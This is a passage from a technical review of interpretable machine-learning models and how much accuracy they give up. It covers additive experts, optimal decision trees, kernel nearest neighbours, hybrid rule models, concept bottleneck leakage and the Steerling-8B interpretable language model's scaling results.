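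The neural additive experts of Xiong and colleagues adjust interactions gradually. The model learns several curves for each feature, called experts, and the main experiments used four. Each expert takes only its own feature as input, but a gating network uses all the features to compute the experts' weights $r_{ik}$, which sum to one for each feature $i$. The feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts' outputs, $o_i = \sum_k r_{ik}\,o_{ik}$, and the prediction is a constant plus the sum of the contributions.

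Suppose two experts for age add 0.5 and 2.5 days to the predicted hospital stay of a 74-year-old. For a patient with no earlier admissions, the gate might weight them 75% and 25%, which adds 1 day. For a patient with three earlier admissions, it might reverse the weights, which adds 2 days. The effect of age therefore depends on the number of earlier admissions, which is impossible in a strictly additive model.

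The penalty is λ times the average squared distance between the experts' outputs and their mean. In the example, each output is 1 day from the mean of 1.5 days, so the average squared distance is 1. If training moves the outputs to 1.4 and 1.6 days, the average squared distance falls to 0.01, and age adds 1.45 days for the first patient and 1.55 for the second. When all the experts for each feature give the same output, the gate has no effect and the model is additive.

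Each feature has one plot, with a band between the lowest and highest expert outputs. On the house-price data, the band for longitude is wide between −120 and −119 degrees, and most houses lie near its lower edge. A second plot, of longitude against latitude, shows that the band is wide because those longitudes include both coast, where location raises the predicted price, and other areas, where it can lower the price.

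Xiong and colleagues count $n$ plots for their model, compared with a number that grows with $n^2$ for a model that includes all pairs of features. They leave out the gate, which has a block of weights for every ordered pair of features, so a reader who wants to know why a particular house is at the bottom of the band still has to look at pairs.

### What each step towards additivity costs

The house-price sweep showed that most of the loss occurs at high values of λ. Dividing the rise in error by the gain in additivity gives a price for each step:

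| Change in λ | Additivity | RMSE | Extra RMSE per 0.1 of additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.562 to 0.639 | 0.451 to 0.458 | 0.009 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.639 to 0.897 | 0.458 to 0.515 | 0.022 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.897 to 1.000 | 0.515 to 0.582 | 0.065 |

The last step loses about seven times as much accuracy per unit of additivity as the first. Part of that loss comes from the training method, since models built to be additive, such as the explainable boosting machine (0.559), do better than the additive end of the sweep. Xiong and colleagues also tested a version of their own model that is additive by design, because each feature's gate uses only that feature. It reached 0.553. Using that figure as the end point reduces the accuracy lost in the last step from 0.065 to 0.037 per 0.1 of additivity.

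The tuning may explain the weak results at the additive end of the sweep. Xiong and colleagues tuned the learning rate, dropout and other settings with λ fixed at 0.1. If they kept those settings for the whole sweep, the settings suited the flexible end better than the additive end.

The same λ can produce different levels of additivity on different datasets. At λ = 10, additivity was 1.000 on a simulated dataset but 0.897 on the house prices, so an analyst has to measure it after training. Xiong and colleagues state a theorem that additivity never falls as λ rises, but their detailed proof shows only that disagreement among the experts never grows and that additivity approaches 1 as λ goes to infinity. In the house-price sweep, additivity did rise at every step.

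The measure also weights every feature equally, regardless of how much each contributes to predictions. If seven of eight features are strictly additive and the eighth scores 0.2, the average is 0.9, even if the eighth is the most important feature in the model.

The accuracy lost by requiring a model to be additive varies greatly between datasets. The following table uses results from Xiong and colleagues for the best model of each type on six datasets. Lower is better in the first two rows, and the other rows give AUROC.

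| Dataset | Strictly additive | Neural additive experts, λ = 0.1 | With feature pairs | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (RMSE) | 0.553 | 0.451 | 0.476 | 0.443 |
| Release year of songs (squared error) | 85.09 | 78.66 | 79.01 | 76.21 |
| MIMIC-II, deaths in intensive care | 0.835 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| MIMIC-III, hospital records | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
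| Credit-card fraud | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.981 |

Compared with the best opaque model, strict additivity raises the error on house prices by 25% and the root-mean-square error on the songs from 8.7 to 9.2 years. It lowers AUROC by about 0.01 on the two hospital datasets, where the reported spreads are of a similar size, and makes no measurable difference on the income and fraud datasets. House prices suit an additive model poorly because the effect of location depends on latitude and longitude together, and the model has to use the same longitude effect at every latitude in California.

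Neural additive experts perform nearly as well as the opaque models on all six datasets. At λ = 0.1, however, additivity on the house-price data is only 0.562, so the model with the low error in the table is far from additive.

### A cost for each leaf

For decision trees, the simplest penalty is a fixed cost per leaf. GOSDT, an algorithm that Lin, Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches for the tree that minimises

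$$\frac{\text{misclassified training examples}}{N} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. Each split adds one leaf. At λ = 0.01 with 1,000 examples, a split at the bottom of the tree therefore has to correct at least 10 of them, or 1%, to be worth keeping.

Splits higher in a tree can justify their penalties as a group. When the target is the product of two features, for example, three splits together remove an error of 50% and add a penalty of 3%, although the first split corrects nothing by itself.

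When λ is high enough, the best tree is a single leaf that always predicts the most common class. At λ = 0 it is the most accurate tree on the training data within the depth limit. Between these ends, λ also sets a ceiling on size. If a single leaf misclassifies a share $e$ of the examples, its total cost is $e + \lambda$. A tree with $L$ leaves costs at least $\lambda L$ even if it makes no mistakes, so it can be the best tree only if

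$$L \le 1 + \frac{e}{\lambda}.$$

The same λ can allow large trees on one dataset and rule out every useful tree on another. With two equally common classes and λ = 0.01, the ceiling is 51 leaves. In the credit-card data, only 492 of 284,807 transactions are fraudulent, so $e$ is 0.17%, and the best tree at the same λ is a single leaf that never flags fraud.

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) criticises an earlier experiment for a related mistake. The experiment used λ = $1/n$ to obtain trees with at most $n$ leaves. With that setting, a perfect tree with $n$ leaves has a penalised error of 1, while a single leaf has at most $0.5 + 1/n$. For $n = 16$, no tree with more than nine leaves could be optimal. A curve from such an experiment stops at too few leaves and makes optimal trees look less accurate than they can be.

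CART also penalizes leaves, but only after it has greedily grown a large tree. It then prunes branches that do not reduce the error enough for their size. Suppose a branch with four leaves misclassifies 2% of all examples, and a single leaf in its place would misclassify 5%. The branch reduces the error by 3 percentage points with three extra leaves, so pruning removes it once λ exceeds 1%. Pruning can produce only smaller versions of the original greedy tree, so it can remove a poor first split only by reducing the whole tree to a single leaf.

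CART also chooses its splits by Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group belong to different classes, rather than by accuracy. Suppose a node has 80 "yes" and 20 "no" cases, and a split puts 50 "yes" cases on one side and the remaining 50 cases on the other. Both sides still predict "yes", so accuracy does not change, but Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to an average of 0.24, so the split is an improvement by CART's criterion. A greedy algorithm needs such a criterion because accuracy often improves only several splits later. Van der Linden and colleagues found that greedy trees predicted new cases better when they minimised Gini impurity or a similar measure, while optimal trees did better when they maximised accuracy directly.

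### Optimal and greedy trees of the same size

Earlier comparisons of optimal trees with CART reached opposite conclusions, mainly because some limited CART to the depth of the optimal trees and others did not. Van der Linden and colleagues tested CART both ways on 109 two-class datasets. They tuned the size of both kinds of tree by cross-validation and gave both the same ten cut points for each numerical feature, so that only the search method differed.

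With depth limits of 3, 4 and 5, the optimal trees were on average 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points more accurate than CART's. Without a limit, CART's trees were slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth 5, but five times as large. The optimal trees also had a significantly lower average test error across all sizes from 1 to 16 leaves, though in examples from three datasets the gap closed as the trees grew.

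Some of the accuracy CART loses when restricted to a small tree is due to search error, so a curve drawn with CART overstates the accuracy lost by requiring a small tree. With 10,000 training examples from a dataset of electricity prices, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with over a hundred. In a simulation with data generated by an eight-leaf tree, both methods predicted perfectly once they had enough examples, but CART used 11 leaves. When limited to the true depth, CART stayed at 98% accuracy however much data it had.

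Van der Linden and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy whether they tuned a tree's depth, the number of splits, the penalty per leaf, the minimum number of examples in a leaf, or a smoothing term. Tuning any of the five was better than no tuning. Limits on depth or on examples per leaf produced slightly larger trees, since neither directly restricts the number of leaves.

The main drawback of optimal trees is the time needed to find them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* likewise reports much longer training times for models that optimise for sparsity. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) observe in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that careful search matters most near the root, while greedy splits near the leaves come close to the best result. Their SPLIT algorithm compares all combinations of splits in the upper levels (the top two of five in the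 main experiments) and completes each candidate tree greedily. It then replaces the greedy branches of the best candidate with optimal ones.

On a bike-rental dataset with a low penalty per leaf, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, usually took about a second. Babbar and colleagues varied the penalty, λ, and plotted test loss against the number of leaves, averaging over three random splits of the data. Their trees were consistently on the frontier of all the methods tested. Such fast search makes it practical to trace a whole curve with near-optimal trees instead of greedy ones.

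### The number of neighbours

In a nearest-neighbour model, the explanation for a prediction is a list of similar training cases. KernelICL, the method in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, applies this idea to TabICL, a large network already trained on many synthetic tables. The network converts every case into a list of 512 numbers. KernelICL replaces the network's opaque final layers with a weighted average of the training labels, giving more weight to cases whose numbers are close to those of the new case. One version weights the $k$ nearest cases equally and ignores the rest. Another uses Gaussian weights, which decrease smoothly with distance.

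If $w_i$ is the weight of training case $i$, the perplexity of a prediction is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i\Big).$$

Five equal weights give a perplexity of 5. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give about 2.8, slightly less than 3 because one case has more weight than the others. Relative perplexity is the perplexity divided by the size of the training set.

The accuracy curve over 55 datasets rises and then falls:

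| Prediction from | Relative perplexity | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nearest cases | 0.28% | 81.28% |
| Tuned number of nearest cases | 11.89% | 82.79% |
| Gaussian weights, tuned | 28.63% | 82.87% |
| All cases equally | 100% | about 70% |

At the last point, the model predicts the most common class for everyone. Settings beyond the peak use more cases and are less accurate than the peak. A similar network with opaque final layers reached 82.91%, so the weighted average itself barely reduces accuracy. Limiting the explanation to five cases lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points compared with tuning the number of cases.

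Relative perplexity is a poor measure of how much a person has to read. At 11.89%, a prediction would rest on about 58 cases in the smallest dataset and almost 9,900 in the largest. Only the five-case setting in the table uses few enough cases to check by hand. Its mean accuracy was slightly higher than that of XGBoost with default settings, which scored 80.99%. XGBoost had the better average rank across the datasets, although the difference was not significant.

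The lead of about five points over ordinary nearest neighbours comes from how the network measures similarity. On a diabetes dataset, the method's five neighbours were much closer to the patient in blood glucose and body-mass index, two main risk factors, than ordinary neighbours were. It classified 75.3% of 154 test patients correctly, against 68.8% for the ordinary method, a difference of 10 patients.

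A doctor could inspect those five patients but could not follow the computation that selected them. With ordinary nearest neighbours, the doctor could recalculate every distance from the original features. The two methods can have the same perplexity, so perplexity does not measure the loss of transparency that comes with the five-point lead.

### Rules for some cases and an opaque model for the rest

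Hybrid models adjust how many predictions have a readable explanation. In Wang's *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) and Wang and Lin's *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), the readable part consists of positive and negative rules. The prediction is "yes" if a case satisfies any positive rule and "no" if it satisfies only negative rules. If no rule applies, an opaque model makes the prediction.

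The 2018 version has two parameters, a penalty for complicated rules and a reward for covering more cases. If the reward is much larger than the penalty, the rules cover every case. If the penalty is large enough, no rules remain and the opaque model makes every prediction.

When the opaque model stays the same, the accuracy lost by adding rules depends only on the cases they cover. Let $C$ be the share of cases covered, and let $e_r$ and $e_o$ be the error rates of the rules and the opaque model on those cases. The hybrid's extra error is

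$$C\,(e_r - e_o).$$

Suppose the rules cover the easiest 60% of cases and are wrong on 5% of them, where the opaque model would be wrong on 4%. The overall error rises by 0.6 percentage points. If the rules are extended to another 20% of cases, and are wrong on 15% of those where the opaque model would be wrong on 9%, the overall error rises by a further 1.2 points. The curve is therefore steeper at high coverage than at low coverage.

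If the rules handle the easy cases, the opaque model handles the doubtful ones, which are often the cases where the people affected most want an explanation. Coverage counts every rule-based decision equally, whether the rule has one condition or six.

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, adapted CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal lists of if-then rules, so that the user can set a minimum coverage as a hard limit. Earlier methods searched for rules partly at random, so users could not reliably get the coverage they wanted. The adapted program can also fit the rules first and then train the opaque model with more weight on the cases the rules don't cover. The opaque model may then improve on those cases, so the formula above no longer gives the full change in error.

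They also argue that partial coverage can improve accuracy. In their illustration, a square contains 36 small cells, and a complex model can colour each cell in either of two ways, which gives $2^{36}$ possible models. If a simple model instead colours the middle 16 cells in four blocks of four, the hybrid has 20 free cells and four free blocks, which gives $2^{24}$ possible models. If the true pattern has a single colour within each block, the hybrid class still contains a perfect model. The usual bound on estimation error for such a class grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so it falls by about a third.

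Ferry and colleagues use a more general bound to derive a "sweet spot", a level of coverage at which the guarantee is tightest. The derivation assumes that a perfect hybrid exists and that the right region for the rules is known. The bound is also uninformative at 0% and 100% coverage, so it cannot show that a hybrid should beat a standalone opaque model. Ferry and colleagues call the bound loose and say that only experiments can find the best coverage in practice. In their experiments, hybrids matched and sometimes exceeded the accuracy of the opaque model alone, while the rules decided some of the cases.

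### A penalty on false explanations

A mesomorphic network produces a separate linear model for each case. A neural network takes the features $x$ as input and outputs the weights, and the prediction is

$$\hat y(x) = w_0(x) + \sum_j w_j(x)\,x_j.$$

The formula does not ensure that the weights correctly explain how each feature affects the output. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true relation is $y = x_1 + 3x_2$. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 4$, the answer is 14. The network can reach 14 with the true weights, 1 and 3, or with weights of 7 and 0. A reader who saw the second pair would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ has no effect.

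The original design also penalises the total size of the weights, to keep explanations short. This can make the problem worse by favouring a shorter but false explanation. For example, weights of 0 and 3.5 also give 14, and their total of 3.5 is lower than the true weights' total of 4.

Hammer and colleagues add a penalty for infidelity, with strength γ. For each training case, they create artificial cases between it and similar ones. They predict these cases with the original case's weights and penalise the squared difference from the network's own predictions. If $x_2$ rises from 4 to 5 in the example, an accurate network predicts 17. The weights 1 and 3 also give 17, so the penalty is zero, but the weights 7 and 0 still give 14, so the penalty is $(17 - 14)^2 = 9$.

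In a simulation with an interaction, the true effects of two features on one test case were 0.67 and 0.90. Without the fidelity penalty, the network gave weights of about −0.005 and 0.009 and put almost the whole prediction into the intercept. With the penalty, the weights were 0.66 and 0.91. The squared error on test data was nearly the same, 0.0115 without the penalty and 0.0118 with it, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the false explanation.

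Hammer and colleagues then varied γ on seven real datasets. As γ increased, infidelity quickly fell close to zero. AUROC generally rose until the penalty became too strong and accuracy declined. With γ chosen on validation data, average AUROC was 0.818, compared with 0.808 for the original network. AUROC improved on five datasets and fell on two.

This is weak evidence for a general gain in accuracy. The changes ranged from −0.035 to +0.039, and the average gain is only about as large as its standard error. Plain logistic regression averaged 0.820 on the same datasets, slightly more than the improved network. A strong fidelity penalty pushes the network towards using the same weights for neighbouring cases, and so towards a linear model like logistic regression, which may be why the penalty helped on these datasets.

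### How a penalty can improve accuracy

A penalty that improves predictions on new cases is a form of regularisation. It lowers the estimation error by making the model respond less to accidental patterns in the training data, but it also weakens the model's response to real patterns.

Suppose the true effect of an interaction is 1 day, and estimates from different training samples vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 days. Multiplying the estimate by a factor $c$ gives an expected squared error of

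$$(1-c)^2 \times 1^2 + c^2 \times 0.5^2.$$

With no shrinkage ($c = 1$), the error is 0.25. It falls to its minimum of 0.20 at $c = 0.8$, then rises to 0.31 at $c = 0.5$ and to 1 at $c = 0$, where the model ignores the interaction. A little shrinkage helps because it immediately reduces random variation and at first adds very little error from weakening the true effect. With more training data, the estimates vary less and the best value of $c$ moves closer to 1.

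The same pattern appears when Xiong and colleagues vary the number of experts together with λ on the house-price data. The table gives RMSE:

| Experts per feature | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.499 | 0.577 |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.458 | 0.507 |
| 8 | 0.451 | 0.447 | 0.446 | 0.477 |
| 16 | 0.466 | 0.453 | 0.446 | 0.451 |

With two experts, every increase in the penalty raises the error. With 16, the unpenalised model overfits, and λ = 1 lowers its error by 0.020. Most of that reduction only offsets the overfitting caused by the extra experts, since four experts without a penalty already reach an error of 0.450, close to the best result in the table.

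The measured effect of transparency on accuracy therefore depends on the starting point. With 16 experts, raising λ from 0 to 10 appears to lower the error by 0.015, but raising it from 1, the best setting, to 10 increases the error by about 0.005. The second figure is the fairer estimate of how much the stricter penalty reduces accuracy, because an analyst who cared only about accuracy would have chosen λ = 1.

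## Concept layers and the information that bypasses them

Tabular models start from features that already have a meaning, such as age or longitude. A photograph consists of pixels, and a separate curve for each pixel would explain nothing. A concept layer supplies readable variables by forcing a network's prediction to pass through named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". How the network finds these concepts in the image stays opaque, but a person can see which ones it found and how they lead to the answer.

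### From image to concepts to label

In the design of Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a network $g$ predicts the concepts from the input, and a smaller model $f$ predicts the label from those concepts alone. Every training image needs labels for its concepts as well as for the answer. Joint training minimises

$$\text{label loss} + \lambda \sum_j \text{concept loss}_j.$$

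As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. Sequential training, at the other extreme, first fits $g$ to the concept labels and then fits $f$ to the concepts that $g$ predicts. Independent training fits $f$ to the true concepts instead.

A user can also correct such a model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the X-ray can set that concept to "absent", and $f$ then recalculates the result.

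Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis severity on a four-level scale in 36,369 knee X-rays, based on ten concepts that radiologists use. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs from the CUB dataset, based on 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | Knee X-rays (RMSE) | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
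| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The concept layer reduced the error on the X-rays by about 5%. On the birds, it raised the error rate by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and 6.8 points with sequential training. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison because it learns from the same concept labels but does not have to derive its answer from the concepts. Compared with that network, the concept layer reduced the error on the X-rays by only 0.007 and raised the error rate on the birds by at least 3.7 points.

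On the bird task, the error rate was 4.4 percentage points lower with joint training than with sequential training. Unlike sequential training, joint training lets the label loss change the concepts, and Koh and colleagues set λ to only 0.01 for this task, compared with 1 for the X-rays. The changed concepts may no longer match their names.

### How a concept score carries extra information

Suppose two knees have no bone spur, but one is healthy and the other has severe arthritis, which the network detects from something else in the X-ray. The network gives "bone spur" a score of 0.02 for the healthy knee and 0.08 for the arthritic one. With a cut-off of 0.5, both scores correctly count as "absent", so concept accuracy is perfect. However, the label model receives the exact scores and can learn to grade both knees correctly by treating any score above 0.05 as severe arthritis.

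This is leakage, in which information about the answer reaches the output through a concept variable without being part of that concept's meaning. The model looks accurate and readable, but a reader who sees "bone spur: absent" for both knees can't tell why their grades differ. Correcting a concept score can also introduce an error. If a radiologist confirms that the arthritic knee has no bone spur and sets the score to 0, the model changes a correct grade to a wrong one.

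*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model predicts "male" by hiding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". As the paper points out, leakage does not directly affect the model's performance, so it is hard to detect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. There is task leakage when

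$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

that is, when the predicted concept $\hat C_i$ reveals more about the label $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents the leakage in the example, but not all leakage. For instance, a network could still wrongly report a bone spur whenever it detects severe arthritis by other means. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes the leakage with binary concepts as weaker.

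Limiting the number of concepts per decision makes leakage easier to detect. One yes-or-no concept can divide birds into only two groups, so a model that receives one rounded concept can correctly name at most two of 200 equally common species, an accuracy of 1%. Three concepts raise the limit to eight species, or 4%. If a model with three unrounded scores does much better, the scores must contain more information than three yes-or-no answers. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) proposes a similar test, expecting that removing concepts should lower accuracy considerably. With all 112 attributes, the limit no longer applies, since eight yes-or-no answers are enough to tell 256 species apart.

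The extra information can be legitimate, because a score for "long beak" may reflect how long the beak is. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* therefore starts with the concepts whose true values are least related to the label. It adds the others one group at a time and compares the label accuracy achievable from the predicted concepts with that from the true ones. Concepts that should be nearly useless but predict the label well are strong evidence of leakage.

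### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

The bird results depend on how Koh and colleagues set the concept labels. The original annotations were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If most photographed crows have black wings, every photograph of a crow is labeled as having black wings, even when the wings are out of view.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably due to the annotators, since only one person labelled each photograph. Koh and colleagues' models matched the species-level labels about 97% of the time. A network can achieve this by recognising the species and filling in its typical attributes, so high concept accuracy may result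 from species recognition.

Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the annotated attributes of each photograph, without the image. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, far below the 70% or more usually reported for concept models on this dataset. A concept model that relies only on the concepts could still exceed 37.5%, because the annotations contain mistakes and yes-or-no labels leave out differences of degree.

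To locate the difference, the researchers trained two kinds of concept model and then fitted a new linear classifier to their concept scores alone. One was a joint bottleneck model. The other was a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers and shows the user a single score. The table gives the percentage of birds identified:

| Concept labels | Model | Model's own answer | From exact scores | From rounded scores |
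|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per species | Bottleneck | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Per species | Embedding | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Per photograph | Bottleneck | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Per photograph | Embedding | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

In the last row, the visible scores alone give 15 points less accuracy than the full model. Rounding them removes another 13 points, leaving about the same accuracy as the true attributes. A classifier fitted to the hidden lists of numbers recovered the full accuracy, so the missing information was in those lists. For this model, relying only on concepts that a person could tick off on a list would lower accuracy by about 29 points, although a network trained with rounded concepts from the start might lose less. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that researchers proposed concept embeddings to soften the trade-off between accuracy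 and interpretability, but warns that they may be less interpretable than ordinary bottleneck models because they tend to leak more.

Saralajew and colleagues also tried to keep the extra information out of the scores. Their strictest model trains on the concept labels alone and computes each score from one small patch of the image, with separate features for each concept. When they replaced the whole-image view with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%.

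Closing the leak accounts for only part of that 29-point drop. The restriction also removed legitimate evidence, because some shapes and patterns do not fit in a small patch, and concept accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.4% as a result. Adding the label loss to the strict model gives a clearer comparison. Species accuracy rose from 43% to 55% while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, so the concepts became more useful for identifying the bird but matched their names less accurately.

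Even the strict model did not always base a concept's score on the right part of the bird. With species-level labels, its scores for head concepts peaked near the head in 80% of cases, but its scores for body concepts peaked near the body in only 18%, because it inferred the species from the head. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. In another test, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. This changed the embedding model's species prediction in 19% of cases but lowered the concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.03 on average.

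This criticism applies less to the X-ray results. Each X-ray has its own concept labels, and sequential training, in which the label loss cannot change the concepts, did as well as joint training.

Saralajew and colleagues accept Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some leakage to be accurate. They ask only that researchers find the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts. Other designs let the label model use the input directly, alongside the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* calls such bypasses a direct route for task information and notes that removing them can substantially reduce performance.

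A bypass can also make a model's measured leakage misleadingly low. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more each predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. The result was 0.052 for a bottleneck model, 0.098 for an embedding model and 0.002 for a third design, ECBM. ECBM's result is this low only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

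### Steerling-8B: known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder

Describing text takes far more concepts than describing bird photographs, and no list could cover everything a language model uses. Guide Labs, a company that sells access to interpretable language models, therefore built Steerling-8B, which has an explicit place for the information its named concepts miss. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work for Guide Labs and have a commercial interest in showing that interpretability reduces performance only slightly.

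Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in the masked tokens in a 64-token block in any order, while an autoregressive model predicts tokens one after another. For the concept labels, the company had a language model tag a sample of documents, then merged the tags into 33,732 concepts. It then trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages.

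For each position in the text, a transformer computes a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model sends this list straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The known part $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each named concept. The unknown part $\hat u$ is a similar sum over 101,196 further directions that have no labels in training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the score of a possible token $y$, with output weights $W_y$, is the sum of three contributions:

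$$s_y = K_y + U_y + R_y$$

Here $K_y = W_y \cdot \hat k$ comes from the known concepts, $U_y = W_y \cdot \hat u$ from the unknown ones and $R_y = W_y \cdot \varepsilon$ from the residual. $K_y$ and $U_y$ are each a sum with one term per concept, and the finished model has at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts active at a time. A score of 10 for the word "goal" might consist of 3 from the concept "football", 1 from other known concepts, 5 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual.

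This sum is exact only because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, and it would be just as exact if the concept directions were random. The equation therefore gives the exact size of each contribution but does not establish whether the direction labelled "football" represents football.

Madsen and colleagues make the same distinction when they respond to leakage. If a concept labelled "sports" also contains hidden information about gender, they say, its computed contribution is still correct but its description is incomplete. They do not claim that the whole model is understandable. The transformer that produces $h$ remains opaque, unlike the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, which restrict the connections inside the network.

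To limit leakage, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with labelled ones during part of the training. They tested this on a smaller model by having a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept promotes match its name. The average rating was about 3.7 when they kept using the true labels half the time and about 2.6 when they phased them out. Benchmark scores and validation loss were about the same in both cases, so measures of accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Steerling-8B itself scored 3.77.

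The company also had people check its library. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the names. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and an incoherent one in 17%. In a second round covering 34 concepts, annotators rated the library's names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for names of similar concepts. These results support using the names as summaries of the word lists. But the lists came from the labelled text, so the study did not test whether the model's own variables match the names.

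### What counts as explained

The main transparency measure for Steerling-8B is concept contribution, which compares the sizes of $K_y$, $U_y$ and $R_y$ and ignores their signs:

$$\frac{|K_y| + |U_y|}{|K_y| + |U_y| + |R_y|}$$

It averages 0.876 in the base model. Guide Labs presented a similar figure in its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), as evidence that the model does not use only the residual.

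The measure counts unknown concepts as explained. In the "goal" example the score is 0.9, though named concepts supply only 4 of the 10 points. When the score is 0.876, the named concepts' share could be anywhere from zero to 0.876. A person can name an unknown concept later by looking at the tokens it promotes, but that name is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong.

Training also pushes the unknown part to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts leave out of $h$, so a high score partly reflects how well it does this. In another test on the smaller model, storing the unknown directions in compressed form lowered the score from about 0.90 to 0.80 but did not change the ratings of the labelled concepts. The higher score without compression therefore did not mean that the concepts were more readable.

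The absolute values can also mislead. Suppose the known part adds 6 to a token's score, the unknown part subtracts 5, and the residual adds 3. The total is 4, and the residual accounts for three quarters of it, but the formula attributes 11/14, or 79%, to the concepts.

When the residual is included with the other two parts, the output layer of the finished model receives exactly $h$, as it would in an ordinary language model, so the concept layer labels parts of the hidden state without removing anything from it. The design's drawbacks therefore come from the extra training losses, the occasional removal of the residual during training and the computation that the layer uses.

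Removing the residual restricts the information that reaches the output layer and makes the model less accurate. Madsen and colleagues trained a version of the smaller model in which the output layer received only $\hat k + \hat u$. Its validation loss was well above that of the normal version throughout training. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending from four options, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the normal version. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its improvement over chance. They kept the residual for this reason.

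Two other results from the company seem to conflict with this finding. According to the release post, removing the residual from the finished 8B model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But that model had been trained to use the residual and then to work without it, which is different from never having one. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described an earlier design with no residual and reported that its benchmark curves almost overlapped with those of ordinary models. Compression may explain part of the conflict. In the later experiment, the unknown part could vary along only 256 directions of a hidden state with 2,304 dimensions, so some of the loss could come from this compression and not from relying on concepts.

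### The scaling study

Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax". Madsen and colleagues tested whether the cost grows with scale by training autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each of four compute budgets per family, they trained four to six model sizes and estimated the best size and its loss. They then fitted power laws in which the lowest loss is proportional to $C^{\alpha_L}$ and the best size to $C^{\alpha_P}$, where $C$ is compute. A separate fit estimated the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The brackets give 90% intervals:

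| Family | Loss exponent $\alpha_L$ | Size exponent $\alpha_P$ | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 or 0.503 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

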